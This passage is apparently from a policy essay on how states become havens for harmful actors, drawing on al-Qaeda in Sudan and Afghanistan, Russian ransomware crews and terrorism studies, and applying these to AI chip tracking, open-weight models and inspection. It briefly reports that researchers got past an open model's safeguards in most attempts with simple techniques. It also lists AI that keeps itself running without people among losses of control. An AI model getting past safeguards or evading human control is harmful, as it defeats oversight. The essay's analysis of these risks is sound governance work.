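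The number of states also matters. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, shows that a system that depends on its weakest member becomes less reliable as it grows, because each new member might be one who doesn't find the effort worthwhile. If reliability depends on total effort instead, it rises with size. For the weakest-link case, Varian proposes a legal standard of due care, with liability for anyone who falls below it. The standard also gives everyone the same level of effort to aim for, out of the many that would be stable. No court can routinely impose such liability on states, but an agreed standard might still give them a common level to aim for.

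A haven adds less to the risk if any of these conditions fails. If the total harm is the sum of separate harms, the careful states' controls keep most of their value. If actors stay where they are, a lax state endangers others only through its own few extremists. If they can move but depend on outside suppliers, the suppliers' governments keep some control over what happens in the haven. Good defences reduce the harm from each successful attack, wherever the attackers prepared it.

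Hacking and engineered pandemics, the two dangers that dominate the debate about AI, meet different conditions. Hacking over the internet is easy to relocate, and a group with an open-weight model and its own computers may need little from outside. But most attacks do separate, limited damage, so blocking nine out of ten of them greatly reduces the harm. Hacking becomes a weakest-link problem only if one attack could bring down essential services in many countries at once. A single release of an engineered virus could be enough to cause a pandemic, and defences against a new virus take time. Yet its makers need a laboratory, equipment and DNA, much of which a poor haven would have to import. If the haven can get them, or learns to make them, a pandemic virus is the likely AI-assisted harm that comes closest to the dike on the island.

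Closing a haven follows a different formula from preventing one. *Failed versus rogue states* (Oxford University Press) treats failed states as weakest-link problems and rogue states, which reject common norms, as best-shot problems, since one powerful country or a small coalition can deal with a rogue state. It therefore considers failed states the harder case, because many may need help at once and the cost could become prohibitive. Sandler (2023), in *Global Public Goods*, adds that those who could pay for the help will be tempted to leave it to each other.

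Both arguments judge how hard a job is by whether it will get done. A best-shot job is easier because it needs nobody else's agreement. The objection is that a country that can remove a haven alone can also decide alone what counts as one. The formula for the maximum has no term for other states' consent.

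## Which states have become havens, and what the studies found

Afghanistan under the Taliban, the haven most later writers have in mind, was both a failed state and a rogue state. Its institutions barely worked, and its rulers refused what nearly every other government asked of them about al-Qaeda. Because it was both weak and unwilling, the case alone can't show which of the two makes a haven. Its details still help, especially when compared with Russia, where ransomware gangs have prospered under a government that could stop them.

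### From Sudan to Afghanistan

From 1991 to 1996 al-Qaeda's leader, Osama bin Laden, lived in Sudan, whose Islamist government welcomed militants from many countries. The 9/11 Commission, the official US inquiry into the 2001 attacks, reported that a Sudanese officer offered bin Laden's aides weapons-grade uranium for $1.5 million. They apparently bought a cylinder and then found it was fake. Sudan gave al-Qaeda time to look for nuclear weapon materials but had none to sell.

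Pressure on Sudan ended its sheltering of bin Laden. In June 1995 Egyptian militants who had sheltered in Sudan tried to kill Egypt's president, Hosni Mubarak. Sudan refused to hand over three suspects, and the UN Security Council imposed sanctions the following April. The currency weakened, bin Laden's companies ran short of money, and Sudanese officials began asking Washington how they could ease the pressure. They offered to send bin Laden to Saudi Arabia if the Saudis would pardon him, but the Saudis refused. According to the 9/11 Commission's *Staff Statement No. 5*, the United States wanted him out of Sudan but didn't ask for custody of him. It had not indicted him, and two of the officials responsible later said that Sudan would never have handed him to a hostile country. Former Sudanese officials claim that they did offer him to the Americans, but the Commission's staff found no reliable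 evidence of this. In May 1996 he flew to Afghanistan.

The pressure achieved its aim and also hurt al-Qaeda, since Sudan kept bin Laden's property and many of his followers drifted away. But no government had arranged to arrest him, so he moved from a haven that outsiders could influence to one that they mostly couldn't.

### What the territory gave al-Qaeda

Bin Laden settled first in Jalalabad, which a council of local leaders then controlled, and grew close to the Taliban after they captured that city and Kabul in September 1996. Pakistan, the Taliban's main backer, had at least as much say as they did in his return to Afghanistan. The Commission thinks it unlikely that he could have come back if Pakistan had objected. Pakistani intelligence officers reportedly introduced him to Taliban leaders, apparently hoping that his camps would train fighters for Kashmir, which Pakistan and India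 both claim.

Al-Qaeda's members could enter and leave Afghanistan without visas, import vehicles and weapons, drive with defence ministry number plates and send cash into the country on the state airline. An office at Kandahar airport altered passports for them. American intelligence estimated that 10,000 to 20,000 fighters trained in camps that bin Laden supported between 1996 and September 2001. Al-Qaeda's leaders could watch these volunteers and pick the ones they wanted, and no more than a few hundred seem to have joined the organisation itself. In Sudan al-Qaeda had mostly paid for and trained other groups, but its own leaders planned and directed the bombings of two American embassies in East Africa in August 1998.

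According to the 9/11 Commission, the CIA estimated that al-Qaeda spent about $30 million a year, including $10 million to $20 million paid to the Taliban for safe haven. The attacks of September 2001 cost $400,000 to $500,000. A year of shelter therefore cost at least 20 times as much as the attacks, which suggests al-Qaeda valued it highly.

### What the Taliban wanted, and why pressure failed

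The Taliban were fighting a civil war and hoped that their 2001 offensive would finish off the Northern Alliance, led by Ahmad Shah Massoud. An attack on the United States might bring the Americans into the war against them. The 9/11 Commission found evidence that the Taliban's leader, Mullah Omar, at first opposed such an attack, reportedly more for ideological reasons than out of fear, and several senior members of al-Qaeda agreed with him. Bin Laden went ahead anyway. The Taliban needed him because their offensive relied on al-Qaeda's support and al-Qaeda had promised to kill Massoud. Its men, disguised as journalists, killed him on 9 September, and the offensive began the next day. The Commission cautions that its witnesses to this dispute knew only part of the story.

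Other evidence suggests strain between the Taliban and al-Qaeda. Common Dreams (2011) reported that a message in al-Qaeda's own records showed fear of expulsion. It also reported on research by Strick van Linschoten and Kuehn, according to whom Omar kept bin Laden partly because he saw him as an "important connector" to the wider Muslim world. The faction that wanted bin Laden gone lost its leading figure, Mohammed Rabbani, when he died in April 2001.

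Outside governments had been trying to exploit these doubts for three years. In April 1998 the American ambassador to the UN, Bill Richardson, went to Kabul and asked the Taliban to turn bin Laden over. They answered that they did not control him and that he was no threat to the United States. That summer the Saudi intelligence chief, Prince Turki, used threats and possibly bribes to get the Taliban to promise to give him up. In September, after the embassy bombings, Omar broke the promise and lost his temper, and Saudi Arabia cut off official aid.

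The United States in effect declared the Taliban regime a state sponsor of terrorism in July 1999. The Security Council imposed economic and travel sanctions that October, in Resolution 1267, and added an arms embargo at the end of 2000, in Resolution 1333. About a year before the September 11 attacks, an American diplomat assured the Taliban that sanctions would end if they expelled bin Laden, according to declassified documents reported by OODA Loop (2005). Neither the sanctions nor the offer visibly changed Omar's position.

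Sudan's rulers had cared about trade and had begun to tire of their guests, but Omar cared little about foreign trade and refused to meet non-Muslims. Pakistan also kept giving the Taliban military aid, and by April 2001 State Department officials had concluded that it was not concerned about complying with the sanctions. The United Arab Emirates kept open one of the Taliban's few outlets for travel and money. An embargo is a weakest-link good, or close to it, and the weakest link in this one was Pakistan, the neighbour that had helped to create the haven.

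### Where the plot was prepared

Al-Qaeda ran the attack on America from Afghanistan, but did much of the work in countries with functioning governments.

| Place | What the plotters did there |
|---|---|
| Afghanistan | Chose the plan, the targets and the men; trained some of them as commandos and later others in hijacking |
| Hamburg | Four students formed a cell and, after joining al-Qaeda, looked into flight schools |
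| Karachi | Learned English phrases, airline timetables and how to rent a flat; used a safe house |
| Kuala Lumpur, Bangkok and Hong Kong | Met, and tested airline security by carrying a box cutter on board |
| Dubai | Bought tickets and traveller's cheques, and sent money |
| Spain | The lead hijacker, Mohamed Atta, discussed targets and timing with the go-between, Ramzi Binalshibh |
| United States | Learned to fly, opened bank accounts and rode as passengers on the routes |

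Al-Qaeda found its most useful recruits partly by luck. The four Hamburg students, including Atta and Binalshibh, wanted to fight in Chechnya. Two of them met a man on a train who led them to an al-Qaeda member in Germany. The member said that Georgia was detaining people on their way to Chechnya and suggested that they train in Afghanistan first. They arrived in late 1999, and within about three months bin Laden had chosen Atta to lead the September 11 attacks. Unlike al-Qaeda's veterans, the students spoke English and had technical educations.

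The pilots learned to fly, the rarest skill the plot needed, at ordinary schools that took paying students, not in Afghanistan. Atta emailed 31 American flight schools to ask about training. In Afghanistan, the students got a plan, money and leaders who could work on the plot for two years with little fear of arrest. Safe houses in Karachi might have served for some of this. But the Commission found nothing that connected the four to al-Qaeda before they set out, and it is hard to see where else they would have met its leaders and won their trust so quickly.

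Border controls in other countries kept out some recruits. The United States refused Binalshibh a visa four times, and immigration officers in Orlando turned back another recruit who had a one-way ticket and little money. Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who devised the plot, told interrogators that al-Qaeda had planned for 25 or 26 hijackers. It ended up with 19 because some candidates withdrew, some had trouble with their papers, and al-Qaeda's leaders dropped others.

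### Ransomware crews in Russia

Russia offers a different kind of shelter. Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and many of the crews behind it have worked from Russia for years. The Russian constitution forbids the extradition of citizens, and the police seldom pursue hackers who avoid Russian victims. Many ransomware programs shut down on computers set to Russian. State weakness doesn't explain this. In *Weak States and Global Threats*, Patrick (2006) placed Russia, as a host of transnational crime, among countries that were better run than the weakest fifth of the world's states but still exported serious dangers.

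In 2021 a hacking group called REvil attacked JBS, the world's largest meat processor, which paid $11 million. The group then attacked up to 1,500 businesses through Kaseya software that they or their suppliers used. President Joe Biden pressed Vladimir Putin to act, in person in June and by telephone in July. On 14 January 2022 Russia's security service, the FSB, announced that it had searched 25 addresses, seized cash and luxury cars, and detained members of REvil at the US government's request. An American official said that one of the detained men was behind the attack on Colonial Pipeline, which had cut fuel supplies on the US East Coast in May 2021.

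The raids showed that Russia knew where these people lived and could arrest them when it chose. Russian troops were massing on Ukraine's border at the time, and many observers saw the arrests as a bargaining gesture, though nobody has proved it. Six weeks later Russia invaded, and cooperation with Washington on cybercrime collapsed. Russian prosecutors continued the cases, but mostly over stolen payment data rather than attacks on foreign companies. In October 2024, four men received sentences of four and a half to six years. In June 2025, four more received five years but were released because the court counted their time in custody as all or nearly all of the sentence.

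Attacks by other crews continued throughout. A permissive host like this can start enforcement for a few weeks and then stop, and its foreign partners cannot make it continue.

### Do weak states produce terrorism?

After 2001, American policy was mostly based on the example of Afghanistan and treated weak states as the problem. Patrick objected in 2006 that officials were generalising from a few cases. He extended the argument in a book excerpted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Weak Links*, where he calls the connection between weak states and terrorism "more complicated and tenuous than often assumed". Researchers have since tested this connection on large sets of countries and groups, mainly by studying transnational attacks, in which the attackers, victims or targets involve more than one country.

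Piazza (2008), in *Incubators of Terror*, compared 197 countries from 1973 to 2003 using a regression designed for counts, such as numbers of attacks, that vary far more than chance would produce. States with chronic failures were more likely to host groups that commit transnational attacks, to have citizens who commit them, and to suffer such attacks themselves.

Coggins (2015), in *Does State Failure Cause Terrorism?*, studied 153 countries from 1999 to 2008 and found that most failing and failed states were not particularly prone to terrorism. Only the worst cases, those at war or in political collapse, were significantly more likely to experience and produce it.

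*State Failure and Transnational Terrorism* (George 2018) used data from 1995 to 2013 and separated attacks by where the attackers came from. Failed states suffered significantly more transnational attacks by their own nationals, but they did not produce terrorists who crossed borders to attack elsewhere. They also did not attract foreign terrorists, perhaps because foreigners find it hard to operate there. These findings are nearly the opposite of the lesson most people drew from Afghanistan.

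Two later studies look at terrorist groups instead of countries, covering more than 600 that were active between 1970 and 2016. *Do Failed or Weak States Favor Resident Terrorist Groups' Survival?* (2024) reports that state failure helps resident groups survive. As a government gains control of more territory, groups become more likely to end, up to a threshold. *Are Resident Terrorist Groups Productive in Weak States?* (2025) reports that groups based in weak states carry out more attacks, both domestic and transnational. The result holds on four measures of weakness: lost territory, difficulty in raising taxes, poor bureaucracy and vulnerability to violence. *Terrorism and the Threat of Weak States*, the researchers' 2025 summary in Just Security, reports that resident groups last about 1.7% longer for each 1% of its territory that a government loses.

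### Why the studies disagree

The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Studies of countries compare how much terrorism weak and strong states have. Many weak states have almost none, and Patrick cites the historian Walter Laqueur's remark that hardly any terrorist activity occurred in the 49 countries that the UN then classed as least developed. Studies of groups start from places where terrorists already live and measure how well they do there. A state's weakness could easily help the terrorists it already has a great deal without attracting many others.

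Researchers define state failure differently. Piazza's result concerns chronic failure, while Coggins separates states at war or in collapse from those that are only badly run, and finds that the extreme cases account for the link. The decade she studied includes the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, which would make war stand out in her results.

The label "transnational" also causes problems. A local man who bombs a foreign embassy in his own capital commits a transnational attack, and according to George's evidence, failed states have an excess of this kind. But the havens that matter here shelter people who do harm far away. Most of the September 11 hijackers were Saudis who struck in the United States, so data that sort attacks by the attackers' nationality and the place of the attack would not link the attack to Afghanistan at all. George's finding about cross-border attackers may partly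 reflect this, so it should not reassure anyone much about havens.

Finally, terrorism affects how state failure is measured. Many indexes score a country partly on its security, so a bombing campaign makes the state look more fragile, and some of the correlation comes from terrorism raising the failure score. Coggins cites this as a reason to think that others have overstated the threat. The studies of resident groups try to avoid the problem with an instrument, meaning something that weakens a state but that terrorists do not cause. The 2024 study's instrument combines natural disasters with ethnic division. This works only if disasters in divided countries don't encourage terrorism in some other way, such as through anger at unfair relief, which is hard to rule out. The 2025 study uses an instrument only for lost territory, so its evidence of causation is weaker for the other three measures.

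All these studies draw mainly on thousands of ordinary attacks, so a plot like that of September 11, 2001 barely affects the totals. No method makes up for the rarity of such plots, which matter most. The finding on how long groups survive is probably the most useful for thinking about catastrophe, because long plots need groups that last.

### Sorting havens by will and ability

*Disaggregating and Defeating Terrorist Safe Havens* (Arsenault and Bacon, 2014) classifies havens by the host government's will and ability to remove a group. It assesses each group separately because the same government may fight one and support another, whereas indexes of state weakness give each state a single score. In a government-sponsored haven, the host supports the group and could remove it. In a government-enabled haven, the host supports the group but could no longer remove it. In a contested haven, the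 host opposes the group but lacks the means to defeat it. At least 39 of the 58 organisations on the American terrorist list at the time had a haven.

Their example is Pakistan, which had all three kinds of haven at once. It sponsored the havens of the Afghan Taliban and the Haqqani network, and it was fighting the Pakistani Taliban. Lashkar-e-Tayyiba, the anti-Indian group behind the 2008 Mumbai attacks, had moved from one category to another. The army had sponsored it for years, but by 2014 the group ran schools, ambulances and blood banks across the country, recruited from the same communities as the army and had former officers in its ranks. Arsenault and Bacon judge that the army could no longer have uprooted the group by force without endangering its own cohesion. A government can let a haven form by doing almost nothing, and may later be unable to close it.

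Arsenault and Bacon also list reasons the weakest states make poor havens. Armed factions prey on newcomers, foreigners stand out where few others visit, and banks, telephones and flights are unreliable. Patrick similarly argues that terrorists are more likely to prefer weak but functioning countries such as Pakistan or Kenya to collapsed ones such as Somalia. Strong democracies have also served as havens. Basque separatists long sheltered in France, which had the means to deal with them.

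Accepting shelter from a government can be dangerous for a terrorist group. The political scientist David Carter found in 2012 that a sponsor's money and supplies can help a group hold together, but that the target country is more likely to destroy a group whose sponsor also gives it safe haven. Carter argues that the host knows where the group is and may tell the target in order to avoid reprisals. Sudan's turn against its guests fits this explanation, as do the FSB's raids on 25 addresses. The Taliban did not give up bin Laden, and they lost control of Afghanistan in the American invasion that followed. These risks are serious for a group that plans to go on fighting, but the punishment comes too late to stop one that needs to succeed only once.

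These cases suggest that havens mostly arise where the host has a working state, or at least firm control of the ground, and some reason to tolerate the group, such as money, a shared enemy, or the fact that the harm falls on somebody else. The Taliban governed badly, but they controlled most of Afghanistan and could protect a guest. A weak host with good intentions is still a risk, because groups survive longer where governments have lost territory, but a well-organised foreign group is less likely to choose it.

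### What carries over to AI

AI gives further reason not to look first at collapsed states. Training an advanced model takes a large data centre with thousands of specialised chips, steady power and engineers to run it, and no one builds one in a war zone. Running an existing model takes so little equipment that a hacking crew could hide in a collapsed state with a satellite link, though Russia's example shows that the work is much easier in a country with working infrastructure. Making a virus is also easier in a functioning country, because the laboratory needs reliable refrigeration and imports.

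For the September 11 plot, al-Qaeda used a haven but went to other countries to buy what it lacked there, including lessons at American flight schools. A group misusing AI could rent computing in the same way, since anyone can buy it in a well-run country and the seller has no particular reason to refuse. The group would then need the haven only as a place to meet, plan and wait.

AI may also reduce what a group needs from a haven. Arsenault and Bacon argue that the internet had not replaced physical shelter, because people who meet face to face trust each other more and can train and command more safely. They add that the size of the haven a group needs depends on the size of the group. An AI model that teaches well could replace some of the trainers and much of the selection of recruits, so a plot that once needed camps might need only a flat. A flat would be harder to detect than a camp,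 which satellites can photograph and neighbours may notice. The historical record comes from groups large enough to leave one, so it is little help in estimating how often five people could carry out such a plot in a country that was not sheltering them.

A state's willingness to shelter a group also depends on the kind of harm the group causes. Russia tolerates ransomware crews as long as they spare Russians, and their software can check a computer's keyboard language before it attacks. A pandemic virus cannot be restricted in this way, so a government that understood what its guests were making would have a strong reason to stop them. That reason may not be enough, since the Taliban kept a guest whose plans threatened their own survival. Still, the Russian pattern, in which a capable state lets crews attack foreigners and occasionally arrests a few, seems much likelier for AI-assisted hacking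 than for engineered disease.

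## Recognising a haven for dangerous AI work

An inspector who suspects that a country shelters dangerous AI work has to find out what people are doing there and why the government has not stopped them. Evidence about chips, electricity and trade can help answer the first question. The only substantial clue to the second is how officials behave, which they can fake.

### Training a model and running one

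Training a model means adjusting its parameters on huge amounts of data for weeks or months. Running the finished model is called inference. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, while a single cluster of a few chips can run it. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to frontier AI, but the figures don't depend on that view.

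The largest models need more than a few chips. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, has 3 trillion parameters, according to Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*. At half a byte to one byte each, the parameters fill 1.5 to 3 terabytes. The biggest AI chips hold a few hundred gigabytes, so a group would need roughly ten or twenty of them. These would still fit in a cabinet or two, and the hardware needed for any given level of ability keeps shrinking. *Open-weight models*, a running summary by the research group Epoch AI, reports a 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer hardware match the frontier within a year or less.

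An AI chip draws roughly one to two kilowatts, including its share of the cooling. A cluster of 10,000 needs 10 to 20 megawatts, and a cluster of 100,000 needs as much as a city. Satellites can photograph the substation and cooling plant at such a site, and grid engineers know about them. A cluster of twenty chips is harder to spot because it uses only about as much power as a small workshop.

### What a small actor needs, and what an inspector could see

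Besides chips and power, a group needs a model's weights (the file of trained parameters), an internet connection, people with the right skills, and some assurance that nobody will arrest them or seize the machines.

| Need | Visible signs of training | Visible signs of running |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | None until the developer uses or releases the model | None, since a copy is only a file |
| Chips | Large purchases, in makers' sales records and customs data | Very little, since ordinary firms buy or rent the same quantities |
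| Power | New substations and cooling plant | None |
| Connections | Unusually heavy traffic, if the developer spreads the work over several sites | Ordinary traffic, though victims may trace an attack to its source |
| Skilled people | Known researchers moving to the country | None, since a competent user is enough |
| Legal cover | Laws, licences and subsidies | Laws, court records and how police treat similar cases |

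Chips are the most useful thing to track because so few factories make them. Since 2022, about 72% of the world's new AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). All other countries share the remaining 18% or so, which makes a large delivery to a small country stand out.

Trade records can also expose movements of goods that governments did not report. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is consistent with smuggling, but it could also arise because customs services disagree about the value of goods and about where goods in transit came from. In a country with a poor customs service, a mismatch may reflect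 only bad record-keeping.

Recruiting researchers can also reveal a haven. Barnett notes that few people can advance frontier AI, so a government would find it hard to recruit many of them in secret. Regular interviews could keep track of these researchers, but only in countries that cooperate. Tracking researchers doesn't help to find people who merely use a model.

Most proposals for inspection assume a government that lets inspectors in. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) consider an agreement between states such as America and China. They recommend tracking chips from the factory onwards, because secret data centres may be hard to detect. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras straight away, but chips that report their own location would first need better protection against tampering. They also recommend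 interviews and protected channels for whistleblowers, which can expose many kinds of violation. They consider inference difficult to monitor because doing so requires knowing about every copy of a model.

A haven may refuse to admit inspectors. Barnett suggests satellite images, power supply analysis and chip trade records as partial substitutes for inspecting sites that a state will not open. All three work best on large clusters, so an inspector outside the country could have a fair idea whether anyone there is training a frontier model, but almost no idea whether five people are running one.

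### Chips that nobody has counted

Barnett's plan for restraining AI would gather chips into data centres that inspectors monitor, so it depends on knowing where the chips are. Barnett thinks diplomacy, economic pressure or the threat of force might work on a few states that refuse. But the tracking would fail if those states held enough untracked hardware, and nobody knows how much is enough. Most AI computing power is in a small number of large data centres, but the number of chips in smaller countries is growing quickly. Their absolute number matters more than their share, because a cluster that could train a dangerous model might be a tiny fraction of the world's total.

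The refusing states need not be poor or hostile. Governments that expect a ban might stockpile chips before it starts, and great powers keep chips in military data centres and will not want foreigners to count them.

Barnett lists 15 ways in which governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

| Reversibility | Losses of control |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Steady gains in training efficiency; new and far cheaper ways of building AI; the development of a catastrophically dangerous model; the release of one; the release of AI that can keep itself running without people |
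| Difficult | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new ones; training across many small sites; failed limits on research; society's dependence on AI; geopolitical change |
| Reversible | Tampering with chip monitoring; the influence of AI companies; states' refusal of inspection; weak deterrence and enforcement |

Barnett calls a model catastrophically dangerous if it could cause a catastrophe directly, substantially help to build another model that could, or be modified to do either. Once a developer has trained such a model, deleting it does not solve the problem, because nobody can prove to other states that no copy remains. Ordinary training leaves many copies on many chips, and the weights of the leading open models take up only about a terabyte.

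The ranking is a judgement, and the rating for lost chips may be too pessimistic or too optimistic. According to Barnett's text, wide proliferation of hardware might be effectively irreversible, though chips, unlike weights, wear out and become outdated. The difference between refusing inspections and releasing a model is more certain. A government that refuses inspectors can admit them later, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they accepted intrusive checks on each other's nuclear sites under the START treaties, but it can't recall a published model. Preventing the release of a dangerous model is therefore a better use of limited diplomatic capital than punishing a government for refusing inspections.

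Chip clusters will also become a worse guide to dangerous work. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, thought that states could probably see each other's AI projects well because frontier training needed many thousands of advanced chips, but warned that this could change. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a training run needs 10,000 chips today, the same ability would need only 100 after about four years at the slowest rate, or after little more than a year at the fastest. An inspector who looked only for sites as large as today's would by then miss most of what matters.

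### When the weights are public

Publishing a model's weights makes much of this inspection pointless, because any group can then download a model it would otherwise have to train or steal. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, explains that a developer who releases weights permanently loses the ability to monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. Copies can run on private machines that nobody monitors.

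Open-weight models are not far behind closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared their scores on a general index of ability. On 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a level that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The comparison included only models that the public can use, and laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

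The lag is longer in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported on 16 October that the leading open-weight model for hacking, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Zhipu, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. AISI's estimate in July was four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. The two estimates used different tests and models, so they don't show that the gap has widened again. Barry's estimate also predates the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November.

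In a sealed test environment, GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes into working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each, as Bogaart and colleagues describe, but it failed against Chrome. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their attempts with simple techniques. They work for Anthropic, which sells a competing closed model, so a second source is useful. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported that Zhipu's earlier GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI set it.

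Some governments already seem to have accepted that powerful hacking AI will spread. In June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned organisations to prepare for faster attacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, took the warning to mean that the agencies no longer think such AI can be kept in well-meaning hands.

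Once a dangerous model's weights are public, any jurisdiction where the police leave a group alone can be a haven. An inspector looking for dangerous biology work would then do better to watch DNA orders and laboratory equipment than computers.

The state that allowed the release is another kind of host, which none of the four kinds quite covers. It may have an excellent police force and shelter nobody, yet it has given every possible haven the weights, which were the hardest thing to get. It is not a refusing host, because a refusing host rejects an agreed control and no agreement forbids publishing weights. Nor is it a weak state that stronger powers can inspect at will, since this category includes China, home to Zhipu and to Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, and the United States, home to Amazon. The governments best placed to draw up a list of havens would therefore have reason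 to leave this category off it.

It would not always be fair to list a state as a haven because open-weight models are released there. Open weights let hospitals keep their data on their own machines, and they let researchers study safety in ways that closed models don't allow. Developers can also make a model less dangerous before they publish it. Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Judging by the laboratory trial and the hacking tests, no released model clearly belongs in Barnett's catastrophic class yet. The case against a releasing state depends on what the particular model can do. Testers can examine this before release, but nobody can undo the release afterwards.

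When a closed model first shows a dangerous ability, other governments have perhaps three to seven months' warning before an open model matches it. After the 1998 embassy bombings, the Security Council took 14 months to impose its first sanctions on the Taliban. An investigation that begins only when a group is already at work is likely to take longer than the warning period.

### Four questions about a suspected host

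The cases of Sudan, Afghanistan and Russia suggest four questions to ask, in order, when judging a suspected host. No international body uses this proposed test.

An accusation that a state shelters dangerous AI work should name an activity, a place and a rule that the activity breaks. Owning many chips is not enough, since universities and film studios own them too. It also matters who controls the activity. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) found that companies based in Switzerland hold nine of the recorded positions in the AI supply chain, while work on Swiss soil accounts for one. Companies based in Vietnam hold one, while work on Vietnamese soil accounts for four. Liu and Turobov argue that neither ownership nor location alone establishes that a government is in control. The state that can stop the work may therefore not be the one where the machines are.

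**Does the government know?** A police officer may know something that no minister has heard. The simplest way to settle the point is to tell the government, in confidence and in writing, with enough detail for it to act, so that it can't later plead ignorance. But the notice may reveal how the accuser found out, and a complicit host will warn the group.

A government's budget and staff numbers give a rough idea of whether it could act against dangerous AI actors. A better guide is how it behaves when its own interests are at stake. The REvil raids, for example, showed that Russia was able to act. Ability also depends on evidence, because an honest government whose courts require proof cannot arrest people based on a foreign intelligence summary that its judges aren't allowed to read.

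A state that is not a haven should act when told about dangerous AI work on its territory. Arrests are some evidence that it does, but a single round, like Russia's arrests of members of the REvil ransomware group, is not enough, so the test has to continue for a year or more. A government that acts on one notice should also act on the next without needing a call from a president.

The last answer matters most, because the others are easier to fake. Alexander Hamilton complained that a state that failed in its duty to the union could always claim it was unable to fulfil it. An investigator can test that claim by offering the help the host says it lacks. An incapable host should want the help and use it. The legal phrase "unwilling or unable" groups incapable hosts with complicit ones.

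### Evidence for each kind of host, and how it misleads

| Host | Evidence that points to it | How the evidence can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Incapable | No relevant law or trained staff; specific requests for help; good use of help when it comes | A complicit host can keep one unit weak on purpose, and accepting money is not the same as using it |
| Permissive | Quick action on matters the government cares about; raids that start under pressure and then stop | A constitution may bar extradition, or a small force may have run out of people |
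| Complicit | Official papers, payments or warnings for the group; its targets suit the government | One corrupt officer can supply all of these, and hackers often dislike the same countries as their rulers |
| Refusing | A public statement, a law, or withdrawal from an agreement | The state may reject one method of control and achieve the same result by another |

A government's silence is hard to interpret. A ministry that leaves a letter unanswered for two months may be hiding something, or it may have nobody who understands the letter. The accuser's record matters too, because a busy police force is likely to give low priority to a fourth warning from a rival whose first three were mistaken.

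A group's choice of targets can suit a state without proving that the state backs it. Russia's ransomware crews, for example, would have reason to spare Russian victims even without orders, to avoid arrest. Money and official papers are stronger evidence of backing, as were al-Qaeda's defence ministry number plates in Afghanistan.

### An invented case

Lomara is an invented country of six million people with cheap hydropower. It has signed an agreement, also invented, that obliges states to stop AI-assisted attacks from their territory. Hospitals in three other countries lose their appointment systems in the same week, and the attacks appear to come from machines that a hosting company in Lomara rents out. A panel set up under the agreement investigates.

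The panel starts with trade records. Other countries recorded $40 million of server exports to Lomara over two years, while Lomara recorded $6 million of imports. The money might have bought about 1,000 AI chips, far too few to train a frontier model at present but plenty to run one. Smuggling or tax evasion could explain the gap between the trade figures. The hosting company's other customers include a bank and a film studio. The panel concludes that somebody is probably running attacks from rented machines, and it sees no sign of training. It also finds that the hosting company belongs to a firm in a richer country, whose government can order the firm to open its books.

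Lomara keeps no register of chips, but one of its hospitals complained to the police in January and a prosecutor closed the file, so somebody in the government knew something. The panel sends a confidential notice with addresses and times, and offers the help of two investigators.

The evidence on the state's ability to act is mixed. The cybercrime unit has three members, but last year the police shut down an illegal betting site at the same hosting company within a week. They can seize machines when they want to, though they may not be able to analyse them.

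Three weeks after the notice the police raid the company, and find that someone wiped the rented machines the night before. This looks bad for Lomara, and the panel tries to work out how bad. Before the raid it thought the chances were 50% that Lomara was incapable, 40% that it was permissive and 10% that it was complicit. It had ruled out refusal, since Lomara accepts the agreement. The panel estimates that a raid would find wiped machines 20% of the time under an incapable host, where leaks happen, 30% under a permissive one and 80% under a complicit one. Multiplying each starting chance by the matching estimate gives

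0.50 × 0.20 = 0.10, 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.12, 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.08.

These add up to 0.30. Dividing each by that total gives a 33% chance that the state is incapable, 40% that it is permissive and 27% that it is complicit. The chance of complicity has nearly tripled, but it is still the least likely explanation.

Lomara then lets the two investigators examine the prosecutors' telephone records. They find that a deputy prosecutor warned the hosting company, and the government suspends the deputy. The panel thinks an incapable state would cooperate like this 60% of the time, a permissive one 25% and a complicit one 5%. The same calculation brings the chances that Lomara is incapable, permissive or complicit to 64%, 32% and 4%.

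A neighbour that has quarrelled with Lomara for years makes its own assessment. It agrees with the panel about how likely each event would be under each kind of host, but it started out believing that complicity was the most likely explanation.

| Stage | Panel: incapable / permissive / complicit | Neighbour: incapable / permissive / complicit |
|---|---|---|
| Before the raid | 50% / 40% / 10% | 10% / 40% / 50% |
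| After the raid finds wiped machines | 33% / 40% / 27% | 4% / 22% / 74% |
| After the suspension | 64% / 32% / 4% | 19% / 48% / 32% |

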